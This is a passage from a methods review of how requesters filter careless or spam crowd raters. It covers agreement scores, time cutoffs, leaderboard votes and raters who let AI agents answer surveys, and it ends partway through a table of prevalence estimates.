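A requester who removes the rater with the lowest kappa or CrowdTruth score loses E and keeps F. Average agreement between raters rises from 71% to 84%, but the share of "hateful" answers is 20% among the five remaining raters, compared with 30% among the five who read the posts.

E is an extreme case. If E had also called post 2 hateful, E would have scored higher than F on both kappa (0.14 against 0) and MACE (0.5 against 0). F would still have scored higher on CrowdTruth (0.53 against 0.31), because CrowdTruth doesn't correct for how easily a rater can agree with the crowd by repeating the most common answer.

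Requesters can't use agreement to decide when to stop removing raters, either. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the worst outlier always improves agreement, until only one rater is left.

### One right answer or several

These methods have a good record on questions of fact. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three Mechanical Turk datasets for which experts had supplied the right answers, and compared each rater's score with the share of items the rater got right. Scores from the better version of MACE correlated with accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three datasets. For raters' average kappa, the correlation was 0.70 on whether one sentence follows from another and 0.80 on the order of events, but only 0.13 on the meaning of ambiguous words. Nearly everyone correctly picked the same few meanings, and kappa counted much of that agreement as chance. Hovy and colleagues also meant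 MACE to weight raters' answers when estimating the right one, so no rater has to be removed.

Agreement-based scores are less accurate when groups of raters have different right answers. *NUTMEG* simulated 150 raters, split into a majority and a minority with opposite views on some items, and varied the amount of spam. MACE's competence scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' real reliability. The NUTMEG model, which extends MACE by allowing each group its own true answer, reached 0.81.

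That improvement depends on knowing who belongs to which group. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52.0% of workers said questions about age would make them answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. NUTMEG also treats everyone in a group as having the same opinion, so someone who disagrees with their own group still looks like a spammer. Training on NUTMEG's output from real data improved models that predict how different groups rate a text's politeness, but not its offensiveness, where opinions did not seem to follow the demographic groups.

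Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, wanted a model that allowed for both workers' preferences and their mistakes. When workers judged whether two product descriptions referred to the same item, their answers showed no grouping. When they judged whether a picture contained something related to fashion, they fell into three groups, each with similar answers. The researchers' first design failed because either preferences or mistakes could explain why people answered differently. To separate the two, they had to assume that workers share a limited number of preferences. Any method that uses only the answers has to make some assumption of this kind, and it will usually treat an attentive person whose view nobody shares as mistaken.

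### Testing the filters on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues tested all three filters on two datasets whose creators had kept the spammers' answers and marked them as spam. The first was DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset where 19 of the 123 raters counted as spammers. Each rating was "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The second was Huang and colleagues' survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them labelled as spam. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 opinion questions from this survey, all on a seven-point scale.

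They ranked the raters by each method's score, removed the lowest one, then the lowest two, and so on, and compared the results with removing people at random. At each step they measured

- accuracy, the share of raters correctly classed as spam or not spam
- the standard deviation of all the answers
- entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same answer and highest when answers spread evenly over the options
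- mean absolute error, the gap between an item's average answer after filtering and its average among the non-spam raters
- KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution of answers with that of the non-spam raters.

Accuracy was best when the filters removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of raters, and declined as they removed more. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, while CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse. On the worker survey, no method did better than removing nobody at any setting.

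This sounds damning, but accuracy is a weak measure when most raters are sound. A requester who removes nobody is already right about 104 of the 123 DICES raters, or 85%, and about 167 of the 207 survey respondents, or 81%. If the requester removes *k* people from DICES and *s* of them are spammers, then

accuracy = (104 + 2*s* − *k*) / 123

Accuracy rises above 85% only if more than half of the people removed are spammers. If a filter removes 20 people and nine of them are spammers, accuracy falls to 83%, even though random removal would have caught only about three spammers.

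By the same formula, spammers never made up more than half of the people removed from the worker survey, so every filter removed at least one sound respondent for each spammer. On DICES, kappa and MACE removed more spammers than sound raters until they had removed about 12 people. The best range of 2% to 4% is two to five people there, so one or two borderline cases could move the peak. Stopping after five removals also leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

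Earlier results for CrowdTruth looked better. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Soberón and colleagues (2013) that reported an accuracy of 0.88 at removing spammers, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the raters in that dataset were sound. In 2019, Balayn and Bozzon considered CrowdTruth satisfactory for toxicity ratings, with open questions about only 2.33% of the raters.

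The measures of distortion matter more to a requester who wants to know what people think. In the survey, the average answers stayed close to those of the non-spam respondents while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then moved further from them as the filters removed more. On DICES, CrowdTruth moved the averages away much faster than the other methods. Every method eventually increased the error. KL divergence was less consistent. It held fairly steady in the survey before rising, and fluctuated widely on DICES.

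Most filters also narrowed the range of answers. Entropy generally fell as they removed more people, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth, which also reduced the standard deviation in both datasets. Kappa and MACE reduced the standard deviation in the survey but not on DICES. Removing E in the six-rater example has the same effect. Posts 5 to 8 each go from one dissenting answer in six to none, and their entropy drops from 0.65 bits to zero.

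Removing people who click at random should reduce entropy, so lower entropy is not harmful in itself. The drift in the filtered data's averages is better evidence of harm, because it is measured against the answers of raters the datasets' creators considered reliable.

### Do spammers give fixed answers?

The few recognisable spammers hardly varied their answers, so Fleisig and colleagues conclude that spammers on subjective tasks often answer less randomly than honest raters. Many filters are designed on the opposite assumption.

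Part of that conclusion follows from how raters were classified as spammers. In DICES, giving every conversation the same label counted as a sign of low-quality work. Removing raters on this basis guarantees that some of the removed raters never changed their answer.

The survey is a fairer test, because the answers on the seven-point scale played no part in the labelling. According to Huang and colleagues, two of the researchers read the compulsory written answers and looked for text copied from the question, identical text in several submissions, numbers the question did not call for, and incoherent replies. The cluster of spammers who give fixed answers is harder to see in this dataset, so the evidence that recognisable spammers repeat themselves comes mainly from the other dataset, where the labelling partly guaranteed that result.

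The finding that most spammers' ratings resemble other people's is better supported. Many people who wrote nonsense in the text boxes gave ratings that looked normal. Huang and colleagues likewise found that written answers revealed spammers who might have gone unnoticed in a rating task.

### What the invented spammers add

Fleisig and colleagues also created two kinds of artificial spammers to find out what affects the filters' accuracy and how readily the filters misclassify dissenters as spammers. Random spammers picked answers by chance, and fixed spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

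All three filters (MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth) handled random spam well. They were clearly more accurate than removing nobody, and most accurate when the number of people removed matched the number of spammers. Fixed spam was much harder to identify. MACE identified it perfectly on DICES, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed there, and all three failed on the survey.

The DICES ratings show why agreement is a poor way to detect spammers who always give the same answer. Aroyo and colleagues report that, after they removed the 19 raters, just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Someone who always answers "safe" therefore matches about 60% of other people's ratings, while someone who picks among the three options at random matches only a third. A filter for low agreement will catch the random clicker long before the person who always answers "safe".

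MACE can catch a rater who always gives the same answer if the true answers vary, as they did for rater F, who called every post "not hateful", including the two hateful ones. In the survey, most questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always gave that answer usually matched MACE's estimate of the truth and looked more competent than people who answered sincerely. A requester can guard against this by choosing items that don't nearly all lead to the same answer.

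Kappa's failure on DICES is harder to explain. Fleisig and colleagues attribute it to the high agreement that a fixed answer achieves, but kappa corrects for that and gives a fixed spammer 0 with anyone whose answers vary. One possible reason is that kappa is undefined (0/0) for two people who both give the same answer throughout. If the software counted such pairs as perfect agreement, 19 fixed spammers among 123 raters would each have an average kappa of about 0.15 (18/122), which may be as high as that of many honest raters on a subjective task. A requester who uses this filter should check how their software treats these pairs.

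These tests show which kinds of spam each filter misses, but not how common each kind is. Real spammers didn't closely match either type. Kappa missed the fixed spammers on DICES but caught real spammers about as well as MACE did, so the real spammers can't all have been repeating the most common answer.

### How far the results reach

Two datasets are a small basis for general advice. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and rejected the other 20, mostly because nobody had recorded who the spammers were or because the spammers' answers no longer existed. Some of the spammer labels in the two they kept may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues had dropped 59 of the 207 survey respondents as spam or incomplete, which left 148, so the 167 people counted as sound seem to include 19 of those dropped.

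Neither dataset resembles an ordinary rating job. In the survey, the filters had only 16 answers per person to work with, which may be one reason they did so badly there. In DICES, they had 350 answers per person and 123 ratings of every conversation, far more than most requesters can afford. When each item gets three to five ratings and many raters complete only a few items, one unusual rater can lower a careful rater's score. The advised limit of removing fewer than 5% of raters may therefore be too high for a small job.

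Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as working time and test questions with unambiguous answers. A requester could use the agreement score to choose whose work to examine first, and remove raters only if they also do badly on a measure that doesn't depend on their opinions. A plain attention check would distinguish rater E, who would pass it, from rater F, who would fail.

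## What filtering changes when people rate generated text

AI-written texts are often long, so raters can save a lot of time by not reading them. Quality is also partly a matter of taste, so careless answers are hard to recognise. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested how much common filters help with this kind of task. Their machine-written stories came from GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones, so the scores don't reflect what models can do now. The experiment is still useful because it compares several filters on the same texts and compares crowd workers with trained readers.

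The researchers reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate generated text. Of these, 32 did not report what qualifications raters needed, and 35 did not report the pay. The researchers then ran an experiment using the most common design in those papers.

### The story experiment

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Workers earned 20 cents per story and could take part in only one version of the experiment.

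In the first four versions, workers saw only the human-written stories, and the entry requirements became stricter each time. The last column gives the range of Krippendorff's alpha over the four scales. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, but it also works for rating scales and any number of raters.

| Requirements | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability | Agreement |
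|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.92 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.16 | 4.07 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Also 1,000 approved tasks | 3.91 | 3.85 | 3.60 | 3.63 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Also an English-speaking country | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 | 0.11 to 0.27 |

Filtering raters by approval rate or experience made little difference. One likely reason is that requesters rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%, so a 90% threshold excludes hardly anyone.

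Location seemed to matter more. Workers who met the other requirements but came from countries where English is not the main language rated the same stories much lower for coherence, at 3.45. Even the full set of requirements did not give stable results. When the researchers used it again with new workers on two other days, agreement was similar on one day and no better than chance on the other (between −0.04 and 0.02).

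### Correcting the recorded time

Mechanical Turk often recorded times that were far too long, because the timers of all the stories a worker had open ran at once. One worker's recorded times averaged 360 seconds. When Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next, the average was 22 seconds and the median 13.

A requester can make the same correction from the start and end times in the results file:

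time on an item = time submitted − (time accepted or time of previous submission, whichever is later)

Suppose a worker opens ten stories at once, takes a four-minute break and then spends 22 seconds on each. The platform records 262 seconds for the first story, 284 for the second and so on, for an average of 361. The corrected times are 262 seconds for the first story and 22 for each of the others. They average 46 seconds because the break still counts towards the first story, but their median is 22, so the median is the better figure for judging a worker.

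The correction can also make careful workers look too fast. Someone who rates ten stories in ten tabs and then submits them together will have one long time and nine very short ones. Karpinska and colleagues note that many workers submitted in batches. A requester who hosts the task on their own page can avoid the problem by recording when the rater clicks each answer.

### What a 40-second filter changed

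Karpinska and colleagues then removed every rating by workers whose median corrected time was under 40 seconds. The fastest teacher in the later part of the study needed about 50 seconds. The filter removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual versions of the experiment. Requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks hardly helped, since the filter still removed 35%.

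Average times would not have revealed the problem. On the first day, workers averaged 135 seconds per story, even after the correction, while the teachers averaged 70.

The researchers report how the filter changed scores on the second day, when agreement was no better than chance. The teachers' scores for the same stories provide a comparison.

| | All workers | Median of at least 40 seconds | Teachers |
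|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| Coherence | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| Likability | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

All four scores moved towards the teachers', and coherence moved most of the way. This is good evidence that the fast workers had been distorting the results, though it comes from a single day and only from human-written stories.

### Seeing both kinds of story

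GPT-2's stories often drifted from the prompt within a few sentences, so careful readers should have rated them lower for relevance. The next versions, which used the full entry requirements but not the time filter, tested whether workers did. One group rated only GPT-2's stories, and another saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together and rated both. Three English teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

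The table shows how much higher the human stories scored. For workers who saw only one kind of story, it gives the range over the three days on which other workers rated the human stories.

| | Workers, separately | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
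| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

When workers saw only one kind of story, the gaps in coherence and relevance between GPT-2's stories and people's were each statistically significant on two of the three days. But a researcher who used only the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. When workers saw both kinds side by side, they found clear differences in everything except grammar, where the teachers found none either.

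### Effort, calibration and skill

The workers may have done worse than the teachers because they didn't read the stories (effort), didn't know what a 2 or a 4 should look like (calibration), or were worse at judging writing (skill). Screening for speed helps only with effort.

A rough calculation suggests that calibration mattered a great deal. If 42% of the ratings had nothing to do with the story, those ratings would average the same for human and GPT-2 stories, and the gap between the two would shrink to 58% of its true size. If the other workers saw the same differences as the teachers, the gaps would be 0.38 for coherence, 0.74 for relevance and 0.42 for likability. The side-by-side gaps were close to this, at 0.44, 0.79 and 0.49.

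Carelessness is a much worse explanation for the separate ratings. At least 79% of them would have to be meaningless to shrink the relevance gap from 1.28 to 0.27, which is more than the time filter removed in any version. It seems more likely that workers who saw only GPT-2's stories judged them against one another. However, the side-by-side figures may make workers look more discerning than they are, because direct contrast can exaggerate a difference.

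The teachers were also better calibrated, so training can't explain all of their advantage. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two. By the time the teachers saw GPT-2's stories, they had rated 200 human ones. They also made mistakes. When two of them reviewed the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, one of them gave a different rating than before in about 20% of cases because of a lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories.

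Two of the same researchers later came closer to isolating skill. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to say whether articles were human-written or AI-generated. Everyone had to write a paragraph explaining each decision, partly to make sure they read the articles. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also called 51.7% of the human ones AI-generated, so they were barely better than chance, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often wrote with AI recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 4.0% of the human ones. The groups are tiny, but effort is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

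Judging quality is different, because people with different tastes can both be right. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from top US writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific compare passages of up to 450 words. Everyone had to justify their choices with evidence from the text. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers judged its passage better written about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13), and the general readers did so about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). Agreement was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers.

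These readers had a small but clear preference, which random clicking would not have produced, though many requesters would take an agreement of 0.08 as a sign of spam. After the researchers trained the AI further on the complete works of the author it was imitating, both groups preferred its writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar shift in majority votes, where the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality fell from 38.7% to 6.7% after such training. Experts are therefore not a fixed standard for judging crowds. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes conflicting results on AI stories partly to differences in what readers value, and one mostly lay group favoured accessible, linguistically rich text. Requesters should ask the public if they want to know what it enjoys, but finding flaws in the writing calls for people trained to spot them.

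### What discarded ratings cost

Karpinska and colleagues paid $144, including the platform's fee, to have 200 stories rated three times each on Mechanical Turk. They paid $187.50 for the same work by the teachers, whom they knew personally, and $262.50 for certified teachers from the freelance site Upwork. The Upwork teachers also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar. If the 40-second filter removes 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings, 348 of the 600 remain. Each remaining rating costs 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for the teachers they knew and 44 cents for the Upwork teachers.

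Discarding ratings also makes the results less precise. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance, is *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* is the number of independent ratings. With 58% of the ratings left:

new standard error = *σ* / √(0.58*n*) ≈ 1.31 × *σ*/√*n*

Removing 42% of the ratings increases the standard error by about 31%. Removing 20% would increase it by 12%, and removing 72% would increase it by 89%. To make up for that 42% loss, the requester would have to collect 1.72 times as many ratings, which would raise the bill from $144 to about $248.

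These figures hold only if the ratings are independent. In the story experiment, a few workers rated more than half of the stories, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Losing 100 ratings from one such worker reduces precision less than losing one rating from each of 100 people.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much bias the filter removes. A common way to combine the two kinds of error is to add the squared bias to the squared standard error. If a filter removes all the bias along with 42% of the ratings, the total error falls when

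bias² + *σ*²/*n* > *σ*²/(0.58*n*), or bias > 0.85 × *σ*/√*n*

For coherence on the second day, *σ* was 0.98 across 600 ratings, so the standard error before filtering was 0.04. Any bias above 0.034 points would justify the filter, and the filter moved the average by 0.41 points. For relevance, the filter moved the average by only 0.03 points, so it was probably not worth the lost ratings.

The answer changes for individual stories, because with three ratings each, the standard error is 0.57 and the bias would have to exceed 0.48 points for filtering to help. About 7% of stories would lose all three ratings (0.42³). A requester who needs a score for each text should replace the discarded ratings.

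Filtering is easier to justify when comparing two systems, because meaningless ratings shrink the measured difference between them. If all of the removed ratings were meaningless, the difference grows by 72% and its standard error by only 31%, so a real difference becomes easier to detect. If they came from careful people who read fast, the difference stays the same and only the standard error grows. Filtering therefore helps only if more than about 57% of the removed ratings are meaningless. A filter that selects raters for their opinions is worse still, because it increases the standard error and also adds bias.

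### Searching for raters who agree

A requester can look for good raters in advance instead of discarding ratings afterwards. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Needle in a Haystack*, where they needed raters to judge document summaries. They admitted only US workers with at least a 99% approval rate and more than 1,000 approved tasks.

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
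| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake in judging the summaries | 26 |
| Finished ten longer tasks | 12 |
| Finished the final task within a week | 8 |

A "mistake" here meant answering differently from the researchers on questions such as whether a summary was grammatical, agreed with the document and included the most important information. Which information is most important is partly a matter of opinion. Finding the 12 raters who completed the first two tasks cost $514, or about $43 each.

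In the final task, raters compared summaries with a reference summary and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534 among the eight raters who finished and 0.080 among 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements.

Zhang and colleagues filtered the larger group to keep only workers who took longer than an estimated reading time and completed at least three tasks. This left 25 people, and agreement hardly changed. The estimate assumed 130 words a minute, little more than half the usual speed for adults, so it would have excluded many ordinary readers. Filtering with MACE, the statistical model that scores raters' competence, raised alpha to 0.380 but left only 19% of the workers.

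The selected raters' high agreement with one another did not extend to agreement with experts. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. Raters from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted workers, did little better, at 0.08. GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same questions, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, which suggests that the experts' scores were not simply erratic.

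The selected raters' scores did correlate significantly with the CloudResearch raters' scores. The two groups may have shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the experts'. If so, selecting raters for agreement would have preserved the misunderstanding. Taste is a less plausible explanation for the difference from the experts, because the question was whether two texts contained the same information. Even when raters agree with each other, a requester who wants expert-like answers has to check a sample against experts' answers.

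### Longer and more fluent answers

Answers from current chatbots are usually fluent, and their mistakes can be hard to find without checking facts, so raters may need to do much more than read. Wu and Aji's experiment used a 20-second delay meant to ensure careful reading. Some of its 100-word answers contained several major factual errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Based on the chess-style ratings, an answer with several major errors would score 41% with crowd raters and 17% with experts against a correct answer of the same length, counting a tie as half a win.

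Despite screening and bonuses, only 24% of raters passed both attention checks in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), where they marked errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. The researchers ran three pilots and recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific. They offered £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing both checks. In one check, a hotel in Dubai was said to have views of the Hudson River.

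Experts then reviewed a sample of the errors raters had marked and found that slightly over half were not errors. These false reports were more common when the source text was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters who could not quickly find a piece of information marked it as wrong. After spending almost £800, they concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, especially as readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study showed a consistent preference on passages of up to 450 words. However, those readers were comparing two passages and had no source document to search.

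Time is also a poor guide to how well people compare chatbot answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 Prolific raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three raters compared each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Raters often skipped the ends of answers, and skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16).

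Raters read about the same share of the words whether they agreed with each other (58%) or disagreed (57%). Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, perhaps because the choice was difficult. A strict minimum time would therefore not necessarily improve agreement, and it would remove some raters who had sensibly stopped reading a bad answer.

But agreement doesn't prove the raters were right, since two people who both stop reading halfway will miss the same error at the end. The answers averaged only about 136 words, so skipping could do more harm in longer ones. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. These would be more useful than a longer timer when mistakes near the end matter.

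### Votes on public leaderboards

Many comparisons of chatbots come from unpaid volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Volunteers have no financial reason to rush or to be careful.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) took 55,000 of these votes and replaced 10% with random ones. Of the three models examined, one rose five places in the ranking, one fell five and one did not move. Random votes move every model's results towards an even split of wins and losses, so there is no obvious reason for them to favour one model over another. The changes look like chance, in a ranking where many models probably had similar scores. Nobody knows what share of real votes are careless.

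Zhao and colleagues also had four committed students rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement was also very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.27, so filtering by agreement could not separate careless votes from honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters for written reasons, which some paid projects already do. *Community Alignment*, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), required a written justification for 28% of raters' choices in its main phase. The project also used attention tests, and its researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

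The best recent evidence on calibration is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among people who kept voting, so new visitors can't be the only cause.

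In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. That share should have fallen if voters had simply become less attentive. They had apparently raised their standards while remaining about as good at telling the two answers apart. They may still have read carelessly, but no more so than before.

The result supports the advice from the story experiment to show raters something to compare with. Choices between two answers are more stable than ratings of single answers, which may reflect different standards if they are collected a year apart. Chen and colleagues also found that a requester can correct for changing standards by having people judge unchanged reference models in every period. Adjusting each model's results for the trend in other models' results reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

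Chatbot companies also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers to their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that test questions don't work there, because the company doesn't control what people ask. They propose showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger one:

P(choosing the stronger model) = ½ + *η* × (*p* − ½)

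Here *p* is the share of attentive people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, and *η* runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for a fully attentive user. This is another agreement filter, so a user who reads everything but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will look inattentive. The filter also needs many votes per person. If *p* is 60%, about a quarter of fully attentive users would choose the stronger model ten times or fewer in 20 votes, and ten is the average for someone who clicks at random.

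Public votes can be reliable when people can see for themselves which answer works. On *BigCodeArena*, voters can run the AI-written programs they are comparing before they choose. Two experienced programmers reviewed 470 of these comparisons for *BigCodeArena* (2025) and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

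## Raters who let an AI answer

Minimum times and attention checks use a rater's behaviour as evidence of effort. A rater who took long enough, followed a plain instruction and wrote a sensible reason had probably read the item, because faking all three by hand was hardly worth the trouble. Someone who has read nothing can now use a language model to produce most of that behaviour. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood found that an AI respondent passed nearly all standard survey checks, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

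Requesters designed these checks to catch inattentive or confused people, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, and models are good at following simple instructions. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test by Prolific in which 125 people and five AI agents took the same survey, with each agent taking it 25 times. 86% of the people and 68% of the agents' attempts passed the attention checks. At those rates, the checks would flag about 139 people and 3 agents in a hypothetical pool of 990 people and 10 agents. Failing an attention check may still be a sign of distraction, but it is almost no evidence that an AI answered.

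Good answers don't show that a rater worked without AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, and they outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Removing the worst performers would have left most of this group in the sample.

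Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts. Those who admitted using AI took 21.9% less time. In a survey about drones and privacy, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that suspected AI users took longer. Their median was 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may also have had nothing to do with AI, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific.

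### Getting help and handing over the task

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help with their answers from people who hand the whole task to an AI agent, though they see a continuum between the two. A rater might write an opinion in their own language and have a chatbot translate it, so the requester loses little. Another might paste in a reason that the chatbot made up, although the rating could still be their own. An agent reads the pages, picks the answers and submits them, so the requester gets no human judgement. One person can also run agents on several studies at once.

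Letting an AI answer does more harm when the requester wants opinions. A chatbot's correct count of the references in an article is as useful as a person's. But when the question is whether a post is offensive, even a sensible answer from a chatbot is the wrong data, because it doesn't record what the rater thinks.

Chatbots' answers also tend to vary less than people's. Suppose 60% of attentive raters would call a post hateful, but a fifth of the raters ask a chatbot that always answers yes:

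share answering yes = 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%

Agreement between two randomly chosen raters rises from 52% to 56%. A filter based on agreement would then favour the chatbot users, whose answers match those of 68% of the other raters, over honest raters who answer no and match only 32%.

Real answers show some of this sameness. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries they classed as AI-written resembled one another more than human ones did. When Xu and Malkin asked what drone operators should do with people's data, 30% of the human answers mentioned deleting it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers covered more themes (a median of four, compared with one for the human answers) but expressed them in more similar ways. The difference between the platforms could explain part of this too. A requester also can't count on a model to reproduce the spread of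 human opinion. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which models' answers only partly matched patterns of human disagreement, in ways that varied between models.

Factual tasks also carry some risk, because a majority vote corrects mistakes only if raters make different ones. Three raters who consult the same chatbot may all repeat its error.

AI help causes a further problem when the ratings are used to evaluate AI. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, raters who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them but didn't work any faster. AI models scored significantly higher when the researchers judged them against these raters' labels.

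### The dispute over how common it is

In April 2026 Gordon and colleagues posted a Prolific-funded preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They used a tool made by Prolific to look for signs that software was operating the browser. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

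Even the flagged responses may not have come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that took the survey for comparison outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues suspect simple scripted bots, which have existed for decades. They found that differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

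Westwood, who had turned down an invitation to collaborate, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome. He also said outsiders couldn't verify the findings because Prolific had not given them access to the tool. Two of the preprint's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. In an earlier test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But those 125 surveys came from only five agents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool detects other kinds.

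Westwood's own work has drawn similar complaints. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it runs together three things:

- people who use AI to help with their answers
- agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link
- agents that keep up an account on a platform and find surveys without human involvement.

They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second, but that the claim that AI threatens the whole field depends on the third, which is much harder. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, and that a follow-up by Westwood and Frederick reported rates of AI use without publishing the questionnaire or showing that it had used established deterrents. The journal that published Westwood's articles rejected this reply. Gordon is one of the reply's authors, and Rothschild is a former adviser to Prolific.

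Rothschild and colleagues correctly point out that showing something is possible doesn't show that it is common, and Westwood is right that a company's secret test of its own product is weak evidence. Both sides may have good reason to withhold details, since publishing them could help cheats, but without them readers can't check either claim.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a later audit of seven platforms by university researchers. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that worked best. Of these people, 2.4% failed any of the five, while the commercial agents failed every time when given general instructions. Failure rates on the platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate (12 of 200 people) was not significantly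 different from the in-person group's.

These tests still missed an agent whose designer knew all of them, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1. Such agents were therefore probably rare in 2026, though this reasoning will weaken if they become cheaper to run.

Estimates for Prolific alone vary enormously, mainly because researchers have counted different things:

| Source | What counted | Share of people or responses |
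|---|---|---|
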